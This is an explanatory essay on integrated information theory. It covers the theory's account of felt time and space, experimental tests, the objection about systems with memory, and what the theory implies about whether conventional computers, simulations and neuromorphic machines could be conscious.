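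The perceived distance shrank most, by 3.5% on average, when the points were 4.4 degrees apart. After aligning the results to each person's best separation, Song and colleagues found a contraction of 7.2%. This figure probably overstates the effect, because they identified the best separation from the same data, and random errors can make one separation look best. At the best separation, distances between untrained places just outside the trained pair also shrank, by 4.2% and 3.6%. The hypothesis predicted a change between such places, which the strengthened connections linked only indirectly.

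Song and colleagues inferred the change in connections from animal experiments with similar training, and did not measure any connections themselves. They concede that the training may also have affected attention or the input to the visual cortex, but argue that neither alternative explains why the effect peaked at a particular separation. Even if they are right, the experiment supports only a link between connections and perceived distance, which someone could accept without accepting IIT's cause-effect structures.

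The INTREPID research consortium is testing a related prediction of integrated information theory against two rival theories. The rivals are active inference, which holds that the brain uses an internal model to reduce its uncertainty about the world, and neurorepresentationalism, which holds that conscious perception arises from inferences that combine information across the senses. *Integrated information and predictive processing theories of consciousness* (Corcoran, Haun and colleagues, 2025) compares the three theories, and its co-authors include Tononi and leading proponents of the other two.

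The experiment uses the blind spot, a patch of each eye's visual field where the eye detects nothing. The corresponding part of the visual cortex receives input only from the other eye. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* (Abbatecola, ’t Hart and colleagues, 2026) describes three tasks, in which people judge the distance between dots, the size of circles and the curvature of a moving path. The experimenters use red and green lenses to show the same stimulus to either eye, and keep the stimulus clear of the blind spot's edges. Laboratories in Glasgow and Toronto planned to test 32 people per task.

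IIT's proponents expect space across the blind spot to seem smaller. Proponents of active inference expect judgements that are less precise but not biased, and neurorepresentationalists expect at most a modest distortion. Earlier studies found little or no distortion, although Abbatecola and colleagues note that those studies addressed a different question. Data collection was under way when the protocol appeared in January 2026, and a search found no published results. A clear failure of IIT's prediction would cast doubt on the approach shared by its accounts of time and space, but a success would not establish whether the brain has any directed grids.

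The broader evidence for IIT has even less to do with flow. The best-known experiments apply a magnetic pulse to the brain and measure the complexity of the electrical response, which is lower in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than in wakefulness. This measure helps to tell whether someone is conscious, but does not explain why a conscious person feels time pass. Barrett and colleagues consider the finding important, but say it fits weaker versions of IIT and arguably other theories too. They also insist that the measure is a proxy for integrated information and not an approximation to it, because an approximation needs a well-defined target and a known limit on the error.

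### Systems with memory

Barrett and colleagues' most serious objection is that the target is undefined if the system has memory, meaning that states before the present one also affect the next. Suppose a unit turns ON only after its input has been ON for two steps in a row. If the input is ON now, the probability that the unit turns ON next is 1 if the input was also ON a step ago and 0 if it was OFF, but the transition probability matrix can hold only one number for the present state. An average of the two would depend on how often each history occurs, which can't be determined from the present state.

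Adding a unit that records the previous input makes that history part of the present state. The seven-unit row does this, so it holds a trace of past sounds but has no memory in the technical sense. This repair does not work for IIT in general, because the theory requires comparing every way of grouping a system's parts and time steps. According to Barrett and colleagues, the calculation is undefined if even one grouping has memory, and typical models of the brain have such groupings. Treating all histories as equally likely does not always help, since the results may never settle as the histories get longer.

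So far, researchers have carried out the calculation only on toy systems, whose units have a few fixed states, update simultaneously and have no smaller parts. A neuron has parts down to particles, and its voltage varies continuously. The short-term plasticity that the time model relies on could be another problem. If a change in connection strength outlasted a macro state, the ON and OFF states of the units would no longer be enough to determine what happens next. Until someone can define system integrated information for a brain and find the grain at which it peaks, researchers cannot use the theory to work out whether a macro state lasts 30 milliseconds or how many units a three-second present would need.

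## What the account implies about artificial systems

Comolatti and colleagues do not discuss artificial systems in their 2024 preprint. Their account has implications for such systems only when combined with IIT's general view of computers. According to IIT, a conventional computer is not conscious, whatever program it runs, so even a computer running a program that tracked time perfectly would not feel time pass.

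### Keeping track of time and feeling it

In the model of time, the row and the delay line that drives it hold the same information about time. When the row is in the state abcDefG, the delay line is in the matching state, and an engineer could read the same record of recent sounds from either. Yet Comolatti and colleagues place the delay line outside the complex and hold that only the row contributes to felt time.

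The wiring supports this choice. The delay line passes signals only one way, so a cut in the opposite direction removes nothing and the line's φs is zero. The row, by contrast, has connections in both directions.

Comolatti and colleagues argue that a delay line represents time only for someone who already knows what time feels like. An engineer can read a signal three units along the line as a sound from 90 milliseconds ago, but only by knowing the line's speed. In a complex, the overlaps between causes and effects are supposed to supply the order without an outside interpreter. Comolatti and colleagues suspect the hippocampus also handles temporal order without contributing felt time. Damage to it mostly impairs memory for the sequence of events, and its anatomy differs greatly from the posterior cortex's.

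Grasso, Haun and Tononi (2021) made a parallel argument about space in *Of maps and grids*. They modelled a grid-like network, resembling areas of the posterior cortex, and a map-like network without lateral connections, resembling a circuit in the midbrain. Both networks represent where a stimulus falls on the retina and turn the eyes towards it. Only the grid has the cause-effect structure that IIT links to the feeling of extended space. Neither comparison offers independent evidence that the map or the delay line feels nothing, because both conclusions depend on IIT's own criterion.

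### A computer that simulates four units

In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, posted in December 2024 and revised in March 2025, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues extended this reasoning from small circuits to a complete computer. The computer had 117 units and a conventional stored-program design. It simulated a system of four on/off units, P, Q, R and S, which followed fixed rules.

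Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, describe how the computer works. Four data registers hold the simulated states of P, Q, R and S, and other registers hold the target's transition table as a program. A multiplexer, a circuit that selects among inputs, combines the current state with the table to find the next state. Buffer units hold the result until a clock lets the data registers change. Each simulated step takes eight hardware updates, and the computer follows the target's sequence of states indefinitely.

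IIT's analysis gives very different results for the two systems. The four target units form a single complex with a Φ of 391.25 in IIT's units, a figure that *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) takes from the original study. Φ is the total integrated information of a complex's distinctions and relations, and IIT treats it as the quantity of consciousness. The computer as a whole has a φs of zero and breaks up into 24 small complexes, none with a Φ above 6.

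Marshall and colleagues attribute the break-up to the computer's modular design and its bottlenecks, the few central pathways through which the parts influence one another. For example, if a clock drives the other units and nothing acts back on the clock, cutting the influence of those units on the clock changes nothing, so the system is reducible. Tononi and Koch had already suspected in *Consciousness* (2014) that a computer would break down into many minor complexes, because each component of a digital circuit connects to only a few others.

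Changing the program does not give the computer the target's cause-effect structure, because a programmer changes what the registers contain but not the wiring. Findlay and colleagues analysed a second target, WXYZ, which follows Rule 110, a simple rule for updating a row of cells. Its cause-effect structure differed substantially from that of PQRS, while the computer's structures remained small and stereotyped. Analysing the computer at a coarser grain, with logic gates or registers as single units, did not reproduce the target's structure either.

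Marshall and colleagues argue that the result holds for a computer of any size, since a larger one can simulate more but has the same kind of bottlenecks. They infer this from the computer's design rather than from a calculation for a large machine. Chandaria and colleagues point out that the computer matches the target's behaviour but uses a different algorithm, so someone who thinks consciousness depends on the algorithm can deny that the two systems perform the same computation.

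### A program that simulates the grid

The same reasoning extends to a program that simulates the seven-unit row. This is an inference from the two lines of work, and neither group calculated it.

1. Seven registers hold the state of the row, with a 1 for D and for G and a 0 for each of the others.
2. To update D, the processor fetches the values for c, D and e, applies the weights 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, converts the total into a probability and compares it with a random number. It treats the other units in the same way.
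3. The simulated row then behaves like the original, and anyone who inspects the registers can read off the order of the sounds.
4. IIT's analysis starts from the physical connections. The weights are numbers in memory, and the register for e has no stronger connection to the register for D than the register for c has. The inequality that made causes and effects lean to opposite sides is missing from the wiring.
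5. If the machine breaks up as the 117-unit computer did, no complex contains all seven registers. The group cDe then specifies no cause on the side of the now and no effect on the side of the then, and the machine has no flow.

Unlike PQRS, the deterministic system in the published case, the row is probabilistic, so its simulator needs a source of random numbers. Marshall and colleagues list randomness in both the target and the computer among the extensions they still want to study. The simulator's table would also be larger, with 896 probabilities (7 for each of 128 states) instead of 64 on/off entries.

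Under integrated information theory, transcribing speech or composing music would not make a program any more likely to feel time flow. Chandaria and colleagues say that current AI systems are unlikely to have a high Φ, partly because their networks are largely feedforward. They add that even a highly recurrent network would probably have a low Φ on a conventional chip, because the chip fetches and executes instructions one after another.

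### Wiring, not biology

Chandaria and colleagues classify IIT as a kind of functionalism about "intrinsic causal structure". According to IIT, two systems with the same cause-effect structure have the same experience, whatever they are made of. Other theories tie consciousness to metabolism or to an organism's regulation of its own body. IIT does not, but it does require the physical system itself to have the causal organisation, not just store a description of it.

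An engineer could in principle build a directed grid from electronic parts. Each unit would need a stronger physical connection to one neighbour than to the other, and a way to hold the state its input gave it. The grid would also have to belong to a complex. If its cause-effect structure matched that of a grid in someone's auditory cortex, IIT would imply the same feeling of flow.

Marshall and colleagues limit their negative conclusion about consciousness to conventional computers. They leave open whether neuromorphic hardware, which copies some of the brain's parallel organisation, could be conscious. They propose to model such a machine, have it simulate a simple target and compare the causal structures of the two. The machine might have little causal power over itself, or it might have a rich structure that either matches the target's or is unrelated to it. The calculation will be harder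 than for the 117-unit computer, whose bottlenecks allowed shortcuts.

### The conscious lattice

If wiring determines whether a system is conscious, a simple device with the right wiring could be conscious even if it did nothing useful. In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* (2014), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that some simple networks of logic gates have so much integrated information that IIT must count them as more conscious than people. A large, regular lattice of identical gates became the standard example.

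According to the theory's accounts of space and time, an undirected lattice that formed a complex would experience empty extension, and a directed one would feel time flow, even if no person were listening to anything.

However, the published row would probably not qualify on its own. With only their lateral connections, all seven units keep their states with a probability of about 0.09. A cut across the middle in the weaker direction removes one connection and lowers that probability by about 3%, which the formula used for the three-switch ring converts to a loss of roughly 0.004 bits. Cutting a single inner unit's connection to itself, with its neighbours held in their current states, gives a larger loss of about 0.1 bits. The single unit therefore outranks the row. To qualify, the row would need either more reliable connections or the larger complex that Comolatti and colleagues assume.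 This rough estimate does not answer Aaronson's objection to IIT, since an engineer could build a lattice with more reliable units.

In *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, Albantakis (2025) defends accepting such cases. Any theory that states sufficient conditions for consciousness implies that the simplest system meeting them is conscious. For instance, two peripheral neurons connected to a small recurrent workspace meet the functional criteria of global workspace theory, which links consciousness to broadcasting information across the brain. Albantakis thinks it is unscientific to add a minimum size or a biological requirement merely to avoid an uncomfortable result.

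This is a good answer to the complaint that a tiny system could have a minimal experience. It is less effective against Aaronson's claim that IIT ranks a large lattice as more conscious than a person, because a theory can allow minimal consciousness in simple systems without implying that ranking. IIT's proponents need independent evidence that Φ measures the amount of consciousness, and human experiments have not yet provided it.

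Barrett and colleagues' objection about systems with memory also limits the force of Aaronson's argument. If φs is undefined for real physical systems, the theory does not yet imply either that a physical lattice would be conscious or that a physical computer would lack consciousness, because both conclusions apply only to idealised models.

### Which units, and at which grain?

Tononi and Koch compared a simulated brain to a simulated star, which does not bend space-time around the computer running it. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, reply that the comparison is inconclusive until someone identifies what the simulation lacks. If consciousness depends on a system's internal causal organisation, then any physical system with that organisation should have the experience, even if people also call it a simulation.

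Kanai and Ma require more than matching outputs. In their example, a target has two variables, x and y. At each step, x takes the value of y, and y becomes 1 if exactly one of x and the outside input was 1. One machine stores x and y in two lasting registers and updates them by this rule. Another produces the same outputs from a chain of components, each used only once. Only the first machine meets their standard. Resetting its y register changes everything that follows, whereas the second machine has no single component that plays the role of y throughout, and neither does a lookup table of outputs.

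A similar argument applies to the seven simulated units. Suppose an experimenter sets the seven registers to each of their possible states and records their contents one simulated step later. The resulting transition probability matrix is the same as the row's. If the registers are taken as the units, IIT's calculation would therefore return the same 79 distinctions, with the same direction from now to then. This result follows from applying IIT's own procedure to a different set of units, without assuming any rival theory of consciousness.

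Kanai and Ma question both choices that block this result. They argue that treating hardware elements as the units is itself an external choice, because a combination of hardware variables might better capture the system's own organisation. They also ask why only one grain can support an experience. If several can, a simulation might have an experience at its own coarse grain, whatever the transistors support at theirs.

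IIT's exclusion postulate would require the simulated row to have a higher φs than every hardware complex that overlaps with it, at any grain. Marshall and colleagues add that a coarse unit needs irreducible causal power of its own, since otherwise a theorist could assemble an integrated whole from parts that lack integration. The registers for e and D affect each other only through circuitry that all the registers share, and Marshall and colleagues cite such bottlenecks as one reason for the mismatch at coarser grains.

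So the dispute depends heavily on exclusion, which Barrett and colleagues noted is not obvious from introspection. Someone could accept that each experience has one definite substrate and still doubt that the highest φs identifies it. Kanai and Ma do not claim that exclusion is false. Their own theory has no rule for choosing a grain and no complete method for extracting the relevant structure from a physical system, so they leave open whether a stored-program computer could meet their standard.

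Other critics focus on what people would say. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (Shanahan, 2015) uses variations on a thought experiment in which artificial parts gradually replace a person's neurons. If engineers moved the function of someone's auditory cortex onto a conventional computer that sent the same signals to the rest of the brain, the person would still say that a melody flowed. IIT implies, however, that this part of the experience would be gone. According to the related "unfolding argument", if a replacement can remove consciousness without changing any outward response, no experiment based on responses can show that the original mechanism mattered. Albantakis replies that healthy adults can check their reports against their own experience and that the replacement could not, but this assumes that the replacement has no experience.

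Albantakis compares IIT's toy systems to the Ising model in physics, a lattice of simple two-state particles that helps to explain magnetism. The comparison supports Findlay and colleagues' main conclusion well, since one pair of systems is enough to prove that, under IIT, systems that behave the same need not have the same experience. It gives weaker support to the claim that no conventional computer of any size could contain a large complex.

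### What the time paper adds

The conclusion about conventional computers follows from IIT as a whole. It would hold even if Comolatti and colleagues were wrong about directed grids because, under IIT, a machine without a substantial complex has no substantial experience of any kind. If someone rejects IIT's criterion for a complex, the time paper gives them no reason to deny felt time to a computer. The choice of theory matters a great deal. Chandaria and colleagues' illustrative probabilities that current language models are conscious range from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on how they weigh the theories and read the evidence.

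The time paper adds a further condition for machines that do have a complex:

| System | What IIT and the time paper together imply |
|---|---|
| Delay line | Holds a record of recent sounds but feels nothing |
| Conventional computer simulating a directed grid | No felt time, if the 117-unit result generalises |
| Physical undirected grid within a complex | Felt space, but no flow from this grid |
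| Physical directed grid within a complex | Felt time |

A neuromorphic machine could be conscious without feeling time pass, since IIT does not treat flow as essential to experience. It might still order events, estimate intervals and predict the next note of a tune using circuits outside its complex. If it described the tune as flowing, IIT's proponents would have to examine its physical connections to tell whether the description was true.
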